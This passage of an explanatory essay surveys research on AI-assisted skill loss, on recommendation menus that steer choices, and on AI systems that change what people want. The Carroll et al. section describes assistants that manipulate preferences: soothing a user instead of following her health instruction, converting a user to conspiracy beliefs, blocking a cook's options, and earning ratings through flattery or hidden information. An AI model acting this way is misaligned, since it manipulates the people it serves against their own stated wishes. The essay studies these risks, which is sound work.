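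Now suppose that delegation adapts. Both brackets must be zero for nothing to change. The second requires s = 0.5, and the first then requires p = 1/3. This equilibrium is a *saddle*, so almost any small deviation from it leads the person either to reach full skill and delegate nothing or to lose the skill and delegate everything. A curve through the saddle separates the two basins of attraction, the sets of starting points that lead to each outcome.

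For people who start by delegating 30%, the boundary lies at a skill of about 0.47. A learner who starts below it, at 0.4, improves to about 0.43 at first because they still do most of the tasks themselves, so a teacher who checked early would see progress. But the AI does better work, so the learner delegates more and more and soon forgets faster than they learn.

A learner who starts at 0.5 does as well as the AI and has no reason to delegate more. Practice soon takes them above the AI's level, and they delegate less and less. The first learner could have reached the same outcome by working alone up to 0.5 and only then delegating 30% of tasks. The outcome depends on whether practice or delegation comes first.

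### Better AI makes losing a skill more likely and less costly

The saddle always lies where the person is exactly as skilled as the AI. For such a person, the model gives the share of tasks they can delegate without eventually losing the skill. With d = 2, it is (1 − a)/(1 + a):

| AI's skill | Share an equally skilled person can delegate | Long-run error if they lose the skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 54% | 0.49 |
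| 0.5 | 33% | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 18% | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 0.01 |

People need more skill to outperform a better AI, so they keep increasing their delegation for longer. The learner who started at 0.5 and delegated 30% became fully skilled with an AI of skill 0.5, but would lose the skill with an AI of 0.7. Huang and Vishnoi prove that improving the AI never shrinks the low-skill basin. They also prove that for any learner who delegates at all, wherever they start, some level of AI skill would put them on the basin's boundary. Any better AI would put them inside the basin.

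The harm is hard to see early on. Working alone, the learner at 0.4 has an average error of 0.36, and delegating 30% of tasks immediately lowers it to about 0.33. But this learner ends up with the AI's error of 0.25, when without the AI they would have kept improving until they made no errors. In the model, everyone who starts out less skilled than the AI eventually does worse than they would have without it, though those who still reach full skill are only delayed. In Huang and Vishnoi's simulations, the apparent benefit can last much longer when the AI is better.

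This result depends on the assumption that practice eventually takes everyone to perfect skill. Someone whose limit is below the AI's level would do better by delegating permanently. The last column of the table also weakens the warning about better AI, because the low-skill outcome does less harm as the AI improves. By the model's measure, an AI of skill 0.9 puts many more people in the low-skill basin than an AI of skill 0.5, but they make very few errors there.

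### Three ways to move the boundary

Huang and Vishnoi propose adding a penalty to each delegated task. An institution can build it in as friction, or people can impose it on themselves because they value their future skill. A penalty of 0.11 raises the apparent error of the default AI from 0.25 to 0.36, which makes it only as attractive as an AI of skill 0.4. The learner who started at 0.4 then ends up fully skilled.

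A teacher could instead penalise AI-written work. In the model, the teacher scores detected work with an error of 1 − a rather than (1 − a)². For the default AI, this raises the error from 0.25 to 0.5. A 44% chance of detection would have the same effect on delegation as the cost of 0.11.

The third proposal is for people to cut back on delegating faster when they see that they do better than the AI. This helps skilled people who delegate heavily, but it doesn't help beginners in the low-skill basin, because they never do better than the AI.

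Costs and penalties are restrictions, and whoever sets them must already have decided that the skill is worth keeping.

### What the model leaves out

Huang and Vishnoi have not fitted the model to data from real people, and they present it as a guide to the possible kinds of outcome rather than a forecast. To estimate its parameters, they suggest recording how much people delegate and regularly giving them randomly chosen tasks to do alone. The tasks must be random because people choose what to delegate, so the tasks they keep may be unusually easy or interesting.

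The main model also has only one skill. A simulated version with two skills still has two long-run outcomes, but both skills fade with delegation. Neither version includes a skill that delegating might improve, such as giving instructions or spotting mistakes in the AI's work.

Another version lets people learn by studying the AI's output. This raises the low long-run skill level but doesn't remove it. If such learning is as strong as forgetting, people who delegate everything end up half as skilled as the AI.

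### Performance straight after AI help

In the model, people who lose access to the AI start practising again and slowly recover. An experiment that takes the AI away and tests people once therefore can't show whether there are two long-run levels of skill, though it can show whether people learn less from tasks they delegate, as the model assumes.

Programmers apparently learn less about a new tool when they can hand the work to an AI system. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. InfoQ (2026) gives the average scores as 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others, but the paper reports a smaller difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap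 was widest on debugging questions, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four people who had it write everything averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and their members chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or able programmers to begin with.

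These programmers failed to gain a skill, which is different from losing one they had. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, came closer to testing loss, because they used fraction problems, which most adults have met before. Participants in the AI group solved 12 problems with an assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave participants three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for a group that had worked alone throughout.

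The true gap is probably smaller, because the researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants in the AI group could pass this test by copying answers. In a second experiment with 585 people, they instead excluded people based on an unaided test at the start. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, which was still statistically significant. The AI group also skipped more problems in both experiments, but in the second that difference could easily have been chance.

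A session of about 15 minutes is unlikely to make anyone forget fractions. The group without AI had just practised on a dozen problems, and the AI group had just lost help they were used to. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so some people may not have tried. Liu and colleagues suggest that the AI leads people to expect immediate answers.

High-school students practising mathematics showed a similar drop in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), a study by Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues. After losing access to plain GPT-4, students who had practised with it scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A tutoring version that gave hints prepared by teachers largely avoided this drop.

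*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews all three studies and concludes that they do not by themselves establish a durable loss of skill.

### Performance days or weeks later

Two experiments with delayed tests found that AI help left people better off. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, gave 2,238 people a short lesson in professional writing. Some then practised by rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool, some practised alone and some didn't practise. Everyone then rewrote another letter without AI. Those who had practised with AI wrote better letters than those who had practised alone, by 0.38 standard deviations. The difference was 0.41 in a second test a day later.

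People who used the AI tool typed about a quarter as much as those who practised alone and reported making less effort. They seem to have learned from the example it gave them. In another experiment, people who only read a letter that the AI had improved learned as much as people who practised with the tool. Delegated work can evidently teach something if the person looks at the result, so the main model, in which it teaches nothing, is too pessimistic for tasks like this one.

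In the other experiment, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay about it, with or without access to AI. Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher (0.27 standard deviations) on a test taken without it immediately afterwards. A week later they scored 5.1 points higher, and they wrote clearer and more relevant essays unaided.

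Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, found the opposite after a longer delay. Brazilian business students had two weeks to prepare a short presentation on a topic in AI, with ChatGPT or without any AI. In a surprise test about 45 days later, the ChatGPT group scored 57.5% and the other group 68.5%.

But only 85 of the 120 students took this test. There was also no test right after studying, so we can't tell whether the ChatGPT group forgot more or had learned less. Barcaui plots a steeper forgetting curve for them, but only by assuming that both groups started at 100%. The ChatGPT group also studied less, an average of 3.2 hours compared with 5.8. Adjusting for study time reduced the gap from 11 percentage points to 6.5.

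These results probably differ because of what the AI does for the learner. Contractor and Reyes combine their estimates with 22 others from 13 randomised experiments and find an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Losses tend to appear where the AI could do the practice for the learner, and gains where it acted as a coach. But their own students could use ordinary ChatGPT however they liked and still gained on average. Those who mostly asked it to explain things still had higher test scores a week later. Those who mostly had it write for them produced better essays only while they had the AI.

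The model predicts that some people gain and others lose, so an average gain doesn't refute it. But the gain does mean we can't assume that AI use reduces skill unless we know how people use it.

### Do people delegate more over time?

The model's loop also requires reliance to grow, and one experiment lasted long enough to observe this. In *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, more than 200 chess club members trained on a computer for 12 weeks. The program alerted all of them to important positions without revealing the best move, and half also had a button that revealed it.

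*How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by one of the researchers, reports that students with the button improved by 30% and the others by 64%. Requests for help rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 in the last. Students with the button did better in training games at first, but the others eventually caught up.

This matches the early part of the path to the low-skill outcome, when skill and delegation rise together and an initial advantage fades. However, the students with the button were still improving after 12 weeks, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have lost what they had learned. Both groups also had some AI help, so the experiment compares two kinds of assistance rather than assistance with no assistance.

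The students' reasons don't quite fit the model either. In the model, people delegate more because they see better results and ignore the long-run harm. The students knew they were relying on the button too much but kept pressing it. They also played 24% fewer training games, and many said using the button made training less rewarding. An AI that reduces motivation as well as practice could do more damage than the model predicts.

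*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a four-week study of how well people spot misinformation, tested participants without AI before and after they used it in each session. Their accuracy fell by about 7.7 percentage points per session in the tests after AI use and by 3.5 points in the tests before it. The study attributes part of the steeper fall to short-term dependency or tiredness.

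Evidence over longer periods comes from observing people who chose when to use AI or whose workplaces introduced it. The Decoder reports on a study of 26,000 students whose homework scores had risen by 18% and closed-book exam scores had fallen by 20% six months after they first used AI. The full effect on entrance exams took about two years to appear. This matches the early gains and later losses that the model predicts, but students who took up AI may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as losing interest in schoolwork.

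The best evidence that established skills decay comes from doctors. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites a study of colonoscopies performed without AI. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before their hospitals introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. AI was not assigned at random, so changes in patients or workload could also have contributed.

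In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved, on their own, 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. The researchers randomized what the help cost but not who asked for it, so the gap may exist because weaker solvers asked more often.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examines 10,419 competitive programmers. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower growth in skill, except among programmers linked to teams in the leading student competitions. Perhaps the best programmers use AI to practise more effectively while others use it to avoid practising. That would fit a model with two long-run levels of skill, but it would also fit a simpler model in which people have different study habits and keep them.

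Huang and Vishnoi recommend following people on both sides of an estimated boundary to see whether their skills diverge, but no study has yet done this. There is good evidence that people learn less with some kinds of AI help, and some evidence that reliance grows, but the two stable levels of skill are still a prediction.

### Is it a harm to lose a skill you no longer need?

Few people who own a calculator regret being slow at long division. Someone with a reliable AI system might just as reasonably let a skill go and spend the time on something else. The model supports this choice when the AI is good, since a person who depends on an AI of skill 0.9 ends up with an error of only 0.01. That error also doesn't account for the hours of practice needed to do better. Barcaui's ChatGPT group remembered less but saved more than two and a half hours each, and a student who never expected to use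 the material might accept that trade.

Shen and Tamkin object that people need skill to supervise AI. A programmer who can't read or debug code will miss the AI's mistakes, and the AI group did worst at debugging. Huang and Vishnoi's main model leaves out this problem because the people in it accept whatever the AI produces.

But the objection applies only to skills people need for checking the AI's work. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz partly because a programmer can easily correct syntax errors with an AI query or a web search. They expect remembering syntax to matter less in future than understanding how a system works. A person could therefore lose part of a skill and still supervise the AI well, as long as they keep the part they need to spot its mistakes.

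People also value some skills for their own sake. The students in the chess experiment had joined a training programme to improve, even though nobody needs to play chess well now that computers play it better. If the button made them learn less, they lost something they wanted, however good the computer's moves were.

A person may lose a skill without ever deciding to give it up, even when giving it up would be reasonable. In the model, people only decide whether to delegate a little more or a little less, and each decision makes sense given the results they can see. They may not discover that the skill is gone until they need it.

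The chess students had the opposite problem, because they saw the drawback and pressed the button anyway. Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, model this kind of temptation with a researcher who chooses between a quick project and a longer one with a larger reward. In the model, AI makes success more likely for a researcher with little skill but prevents learning by doing. If quick rewards are tempting and self-control takes effort, AI can make the researcher worse off even if they never use it, whereas an extra option ordinarily can't make anyone worse off because they can ignore it. AI can also lead the researcher to acquire more skill, a result that Fudenberg and Levine call more surprising.

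On this view, knowing that a person freely chose to delegate isn't enough to judge whether they are better off. A programmer who stops memorising syntax to spend more time on design has lost a skill but may be better off. A chess student who joined to improve and keeps pressing the button has also chosen freely, but is further from what they wanted.

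## Limiting the options a person is shown

The chess students had a button that revealed the best move. A less intrusive assistant could rule out the bad moves and leave the student to choose among the rest. In a firefighting game, an AI system that narrowed people's options in this way helped them save more forest. But in a mathematical model of online recommendations, narrowing a person's options today changes what they will choose later.

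### Fighting a fire with fewer options

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had people play a game about fighting a wildfire on a map of 100 tiles. Each turn, the player puts out the fire on one burning tile. The other fires may spread to healthy neighbouring tiles, more easily where there are more trees, and each burns out after three turns. The score is the number of healthy tiles left at the end.

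An AI agent trained on 150,000 simulated games rates how useful it would be to put out each burning tile. The system rescales the ratings so that the best tile gets 1 and the worst gets 0, and the player can choose only tiles within a distance ε of the best. Suppose five tiles are rated 1, 0.95, 0.91, 0.6 and 0. With ε = 0.1, the player can choose any of the top three, and the other two appear faded. With ε = 1 the player can choose any burning tile, and with ε = 0 almost always only the AI's favourite. (A small random boost to every rating except the best occasionally lets in a tile just outside the limit.)

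The random boost also makes ε easier to choose, because it ensures that similar values of ε give similar average results. A search algorithm can therefore test the middle of a range and treat the result as a guide to the whole range. It starts with two ranges, 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1. It then drops any range that does clearly worse than the best one, halves the rest and tests the new ranges with more games.

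In the study, 1,600 people played ten games each, and the researchers later ran the search on the recorded results. Players did best when ε was about 0.1. By the study's measure, which counts the tiles that catch fire, they did 29.65% better than people who could choose any burning tile and 2.31% better than the AI playing alone.

The best value of ε should always do at least about as well as the person or the AI alone, since the two ends of the range correspond to those cases. A value in between beat both, which the setup doesn't guarantee. But the researchers picked the best value using the same games they used to measure its advantage, which tends to exaggerate the advantage, and the measured margin was only 2.31%.

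The study doesn't show whether the restriction had a lasting effect on the players. Each person's ten games mixed different values of ε, and the researchers report no test of how people played after the restriction ended. The search algorithm treats the average result at each ε as fixed, whatever the players did before, which rules out such an effect by assumption.

Unaided games before and after the restricted ones would fill this gap. Varying when the restriction begins would also be useful. In the model from *Exploratory Responsiveness and Adaptive Rigidity under AI-Assisted Optimization* (2026), help that comes before a learner has tried different approaches can leave less variety in what they do afterwards than the same help given later. This happens when learners expand their range of approaches faster than the effects of the help wear off.

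### Menus, memory and preferences

Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, model a platform that recommends things to one person over many rounds. The model has three parts:

- The *menu* is the k items, out of n, that the platform shows in a given round. The person chooses one of them.
- The *memory* is the share of the person's past choices that went to each item.
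- The *preference model* is a rule that turns this memory into a score between 0 and 1 for each item. The person's chance of choosing an item on the menu is proportional to its score, so an item with a score of 0.6 beats one with 0.2 three times out of four.

The platform earns a reward, such as advertising revenue, that depends on what the person chooses. It must also keep the person's choices varied enough overall. It doesn't know the preference model at first and has to learn it from the person's choices.

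Suppose a platform offers comedies, thrillers and documentaries, two at a time, and the score of each is 0.2 plus 0.8 times its share of past choices. The person likes what is familiar, but no score ever falls below 0.2. The platform's influence over the next choice then depends on the person's history:

| Past choices (comedies, thrillers, documentaries) | Scores | Highest chance of a documentary next |
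|---|---|---|
| a third each | 0.47, 0.47, 0.47 | 50% |
| half, half, none | 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 | 25% |
| all comedies | 1, 0.2, 0.2 | 50% |

A platform can more easily interest someone in documentaries if they have watched only comedies than if they have watched both comedies and thrillers. It can show the person who has watched only comedies a choice between documentaries and thrillers, which are equally unfamiliar to them.

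Agarwal and Brown (2023), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, give an exact test of which mixes of choices the platform can bring about, on average, from a given history. Let x be the share of choices the platform wants an item to get and f the item's current score. For each item, calculate

k × (x/f) ÷ (the sum of x/f over all items).

The platform can achieve the mix if no item's result is above 1. With menus of two, this means no item's x/f can be larger than the others' combined. For the person who has never watched a documentary but has watched the other two equally, an even mix gives an x/f of 1.67 for documentaries and 0.56 for each of the others. The others' combined x/f is only 1.11, so the platform can't produce an even mix straight away.

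### What the platform can achieve over time

The platform can go further by changing the person's memory. Suppose it always shows comedies, together with whichever of the other two the person has chosen less. Someone with an even history chooses comedies half the time at first. Those choices raise the score for comedies, so the person chooses them more often, and the share of comedies eventually settles at about 71%. No other sequence of menus could sustain a higher share.

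This limit depends on how much the person explores, which the minimum score represents. If the minimum score is 0.05 instead of 0.2, with the familiarity term adjusted to keep the maximum at 1, the platform can get comedies to 91%. With a minimum of 0.01, it can get them to 98%. More generally, the 2023 paper proves that a platform can learn to earn nearly as much from a person as it would from the best fixed mix of choices, even if that mix is almost entirely one item. The proof applies to people whose liking for an item grows roughly in proportion to its familiarity and whose older choices gradually matter less.

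Agarwal and Brown don't study what happens when the platform stops narrowing the choice, but we can extend the film example. Suppose someone has made 100 choices, 71 of them comedies, and the platform now shows all three kinds every time. At first, the person chooses comedies about 55% of the time. On average, they need roughly 400 more choices before the share of comedies in their history falls halfway from 71% back to a third.

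The person in this example eventually returns to an even mix, so the menus have a long-lasting but temporary effect. If the minimum score were zero, the person would choose each kind in proportion to their past choices and would, on average, stay at whatever mix the menus had produced.

### Mixes that are always within reach

Agarwal and Brown's 2022 paper focuses on mixes that the platform can bring about immediately, whatever the person has chosen before. The film example has no such mixes, because for each kind of film, some history limits its share to 25%, and three shares of at most 25% can't add up to 100%. If the minimum score were 0.5, an even mix would always be possible.

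A platform with more items has more options. Agarwal and Brown prove that if the minimum score is high enough for the size of the menu and the number of items, the platform can always get close to any sufficiently varied mix. They measure variety by *entropy*, which is highest when a person chooses every item equally often. For example, with 1,000 videos, menus of five and a minimum score of 0.25, their result guarantees that the platform can get the person to spread their choices evenly over any 100 videos. The exact test in the 2023 paper shows that any 17 are enough.

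In such cases, earlier menus can't permanently narrow a person's choices, because the platform can always restore the variety by showing suitable menus. But it has to choose to do so. Agarwal and Brown argue that it has some reason to, since a platform that avoids leading people down "rabbit holes" keeps more options open for itself.

### What the platform cannot do

Even a platform that knows the preference model exactly may be unable to do as well as the best fixed menu strategy would have. *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* proves this with an example involving three main items, a, b and c, and menus of two. At first only a and b earn the platform money, so it has to show them almost every time to avoid losing income, but then c becomes the only profitable item.

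If the platform had shown b and c from the start, the person would now choose c about half the time. But the person has hardly ever chosen c, so its score is low. For it to catch up, the person must choose c nearly half as many times as there were rounds in the first phase. The platform could have prepared by showing c earlier, but that would have been a mistake if c had never become profitable.

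Another example in the paper shows that choosing items in some mixes makes those mixes impossible to maintain. Two items start with equal scores, but choosing the first makes the second less attractive. If the person chooses the first item half the time during the first half of the rounds, the platform can't get them to choose the second more than about 43% of the time by the end, even if it is always on the menu.

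Learning what a person would prefer after a different history can also take a very long time. In the 2022 model, old choices count as much as new ones, so each change takes longer than the last. To lower an item's share by 50 percentage points, the platform has to make the person's history at least 1.5 times as long. Ten such changes would make it at least 58 times as long.

The 2023 paper adds that finding the best self-sustaining mix, or even approximating it, is computationally intractable in general. These results limit how precisely a platform can steer someone, but they concern worst cases and demanding standards. The platform in the film example more than doubled the share of comedies with a simple rule.

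### When narrowing changes the standard

The wildfire study can show that narrowing the options helped because the rules of the game fix the score, so a saved tile counts the same whichever tiles the player was allowed to choose. But it can measure the effect of narrowing only by that score. A player who would rather protect one corner of the forest, or learn to fight fires unaided, might be worse off with the restriction. The AI would also have no reason to keep the tiles this player needs among the options, since it rates tiles by how much forest they save.

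The menu model has no such fixed standard, because its reward belongs to the platform and the person's scores change with the menus. After a year of comedies, those scores would favour comedies partly because the platform had kept showing them. Judging the menus by the scores would therefore credit the platform with satisfying a preference it had helped create. How to evaluate such changes in preference is a separate problem.

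### Lasting effects in cafeterias and on social media

Removing options doesn't always make people like what remains. In *Meat-Free Day Reduces Greenhouse Gas Emissions but Poses Challenges for Customer Retention*, Russo, Gligorić and colleagues (2025) studied 12 cafeterias on a Swiss university campus that served only plant-based meals on one randomly chosen weekday each week. They analysed 67 of these days over 18 months. The share of animal-based meals was about 3.5% higher on the day after a meat-free day than it was two or more days after.

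The cafeterias sold 16.8% fewer meals on meat-free days, probably because some people avoided the restriction by eating elsewhere. In the menu model, the person must always choose from the menu, so the platform has more power than a cafeteria whose customers can leave. The study also compared days within the same 18 months, so it could have missed a gradual change in taste that affected all of those days.

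A larger change in what people see can have more lasting effects. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 4,965 American users of the social network X. For about seven weeks, the researchers paid people to use either the algorithmic feed, which selects and ranks posts, or the chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts they follow in time order.

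Among people who had used the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative in their views on policy and current events. They were also more likely to follow conservative activists. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect on their views or on the accounts they followed.

This looks like hysteresis, and the accounts people follow could plausibly explain it. After the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm than in the feeds of those who hadn't. Going back to the chronological setting would therefore not have restored their old feeds. People's views may last partly because their earlier choices still determine what they see, even if their underlying preferences haven't changed.

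But the asymmetry comes from comparing two groups who had chosen different settings before the experiment, not from switching the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences between the groups, such as a desire for control, could explain part of it. The algorithm also added posts from accounts that people didn't follow, so the experiment tested more than the effect of narrowing what people saw.

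Recommendation systems can also make the effects of a temporary change last. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a temporary campaign on a platform led to persistent changes in engagement. The evidence suggests that the recommender learned from people's behaviour during the campaign and adjusted what it showed them. Ending a restriction may therefore not fully undo its effects if the system keeps using what it learned while the restriction was in place.

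Longer experiments would help separate these explanations. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that experiments on real platforms tend to observe people for short periods, while simulations can cover longer periods but depend on their assumptions. To find out whether the menus changed the person, researchers could restore the original range of options, reset the followed accounts and the recommender, and track what the person chooses.

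## Assistance that changes what a person wants

Once an assistant has changed what a person wants, whether they have reached their own optimum depends on whether we judge by their old preferences or their new ones. For example, a film platform that has changed a viewer's taste may have served them well by this year's taste but badly by last year's.

The same outcome can score very differently by a person's old and new measures. In the landscape with two minima, the person whose measure changed finished at −1.04, where the cost is −0.31 by the new measure and 0.32 by the old one. By the old measure, that is slightly worse than where they started and much worse than the −0.31 available at 1.04.

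*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman called Alice who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, has learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though the Alice who gave the instruction might be horrified.

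### A decision process with changing rewards

Researchers often describe an AI system's task as a *Markov decision process*. This process consists of possible states of the world, actions, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and one fixed reward function that scores every step. The system looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns the highest total score.

Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change. Their *dynamic reward Markov decision process* has five parts:

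- the states of the outside world, s
- the person's possible cognitive states, θ, which include preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how they judge things
- the system's actions, a
- a transition rule, which gives the probabilities of the next s and the next θ from the present s, θ and a
- a reward function for each θ, which scores any step as the person would score it in that cognitive state.

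Because of the last part, one step can have several scores. A person can judge now how they would feel about being happily manipulated later, and the model keeps that judgment separate from the one they would make at the time.

In the main example, Bob is either a sceptic or a believer in conspiracy theories. At each step, the system can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which makes him a sceptic. He scores the two actions like this:

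| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Believing Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts as a sceptic and the process lasts ten steps. If the system never shows him conspiracy theories, the total is 100 by the sceptic's scores and −1,000 by the believer's. If it always shows them, the totals are −1,000 and 1,000 respectively. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this *normatively ambiguous*, because no policy is best by every reward function the person could have.

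One natural compromise is to score each step as Bob would at that moment. Showing him conspiracy theories throughout scores −100 for the first step and 100 for each of the other nine, a total of 800. Leaving him alone scores 10 per step, a total of 100. With H steps, the totals are 100H − 200 and 10H, so a system that maximises this sum will convert Bob whenever it has at least three steps.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who has two possible cognitive states and cannot return to the first after leaving it. A system that plans far enough ahead will change the person if it can then keep them at a higher average score than they could ever reach unchanged.

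### Eight answers to whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give the system. A second example, which they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, helps show how the objectives differ. Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him to start, but he would dislike the life of a poet and score it at −10 per step.

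| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob, starting as a sceptic | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | the person's at each moment | converts him | leaves him alone |
| Final | the person's at the end | converts him | pushes him into poetry until the last step |
| Initial | the person's at the start | leaves him alone | pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts | those the person would have had without the system | leaves him alone | pushes him into poetry |
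| Constrained real-time | the person's at each moment, but the system must not change how their preferences develop | leaves him alone | leaves him alone |
| Myopic | the person's now, for the next step only | leaves him alone | pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged | those of one version of the person, chosen by the designer | depends on the version | depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | those of every version the person could become | leaves him alone | leaves him alone |

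The final objective gives the system the most freedom to influence people. Converting Bob is worthwhile even over a single step, because the believer he becomes scores that step at 100, while the sceptic he would have remained scores inaction at 10. With Derek, the best plan is to keep him writing until just before the end and then stop, so that his ambition returns in time for him to approve of years he disliked at the time. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the usual training of chatbots, in which people rate finished responses. Flattering people or hiding information from them can raise those ratings.

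Judging everything by the initial preferences protects Bob if he starts as a sceptic, but if he starts as a believer, the system keeps him one and converts him back if he changes his mind. This objective can also give the system an incentive to change people, as when Derek's original ambition leads it to turn him into someone who hates poetry. Using the preferences he would have had without the system doesn't help, because he would have kept the same ambition.

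Planning only one step ahead removes the incentive to convert Bob, because the first step carries a penalty of 100. But a news recommender that plans this way favours clickbait, which readers enjoy at first but later find disillusioning. A system with a longer horizon would take that disillusionment into account.

The privileged objective gives good results if the designer picks the right version of the person. Carroll and colleagues show how hard that can be with the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which would energise her. Tired Diana scores being left alone at 10 and being nudged at −100, while energised Diana scores being left alone at −100 and being nudged at 100.

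These numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would side with sceptical Bob and energised Diana, but an objective that uses only the mathematical structure must treat both cases alike. Every other objective in the table that protects Bob therefore leaves Diana on the couch. A designer can treat the cases differently by favouring a different version of the person in each, but this means deciding whose preferences to trust.

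Adding up the scores also means assuming that a point from one version of Bob is worth the same as a point from another. If sceptical Bob knew how the system calculated the totals, he could protect himself in the ten-step case by scoring the conversion at −1,000 instead of −100. Believing Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop.

An assistant can exploit changing preferences just by restricting what people do. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cook and a robot making soup in a computer game, where each dish needs three onions and one plate. The cook's liking for onion work is a number from 0 to 1, and the liking for plate work is 1 minus that number. Delivering an onion moves the number halfway to 1, and delivering a plate moves it halfway to 0.

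A cook who starts at 0 is at 0.5 after one onion and 0.875 after three. Each dish has three times as much onion work as plate work, so someone who likes only onions can earn up to 3 points of enjoyment per dish, compared with 1 for someone who likes only plates. A robot with the real-time or final objective therefore has reason to block the plates until the cook gives in and learns to like onions. A robot with the initial objective has reason to keep the cook away from the onions, in case the cook comes to like them.

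### Unambiguous desirability and its cost

The last objective in the table, ParetoUD, is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. They call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if every version of the person whom the system could bring about gives it at least as high a total score as inaction. ParetoUD chooses a policy that passes this test and for which no other passing policy would raise one version's score without lowering another's.

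The proposal allows some influence. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, and he scores this situation at −1. The AI can make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. Since he always drinks one unit less than he aims for, he then drinks two. ParetoUD recommends doing this because every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one.

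But the Charlie who now aims for three is anxious and disappointed, and scores his situation at −5. Judging by its own standard, each version of Charlie prefers the policy to inaction, yet the score he gives his situation at the time has fallen from −1 to −5. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess. It shows that agreement between all the versions does not guarantee that the person is better off while living through the change.

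More often, the test rules out too much. For Bob and Diana, only inaction passes. The test also allows no trade-offs, even when the gain is far larger than the loss. Suppose a tutor's encouragement would make a reluctant pupil keener by next year. If the pupil would score the result one point worse today but a hundred points better next year, the test forbids the encouragement. And because cognitive states include moods, the test could forbid a stroke patient's therapy just because the patient might wish, after three days in a mitt, that it had never begun.

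Inaction can also be hard to define. A recommender has to show something, so the designer has to choose what counts as doing nothing, and that choice affects which policies pass. Carroll and colleagues accept that their proposal is very cautious. If no action passes, they suggest asking whether to build the system at all. The alternative is to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong.

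### Preferences that people construct when asked

All eight objectives assume that each version of the person has definite preferences. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who edited *The Construction of Preference* (2006), are leading proponents of the view that people often have none until someone asks. According to this research, which Kanwal and Tran (2026) summarise in *Constructive Alignment*, people assemble many preferences on the spot from the wording of the question, the available comparisons and other cues. Their answers can differ depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. For example, someone might choose one bet over another yet ask a higher price for the bet they turned down. If people form their preferences this way, there may be no earlier optimum for an assistant to help them find.

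Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) ran the best-known experiments on this, reported in *Coherent Arbitrariness*. They showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might have to buy one of the products. Those whose last two digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $55.64 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16.09 for those in the bottom fifth.

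A number that influences a later judgment in this way is called an *anchor*. Anchors had an effect even when people knew exactly what they were pricing. Because the students may not have known what keyboards were worth, the researchers turned to an unpleasant noise, which had no market price. People listened to it through headphones and then said how much they would need to be paid to hear it again. Students first asked about repeating the noise for 50 cents demanded an average of 60 cents, compared with 40 cents for students first asked about 10 cents. The gap didn't close over nine trials, and the high-anchor group heard fewer sounds and earned less money.

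The order of the questions mattered too. Ninety students priced the noise at three lengths, some starting with the shortest and some with the longest:

| Length of the noise | Average price, shortest first | Average price, longest first |
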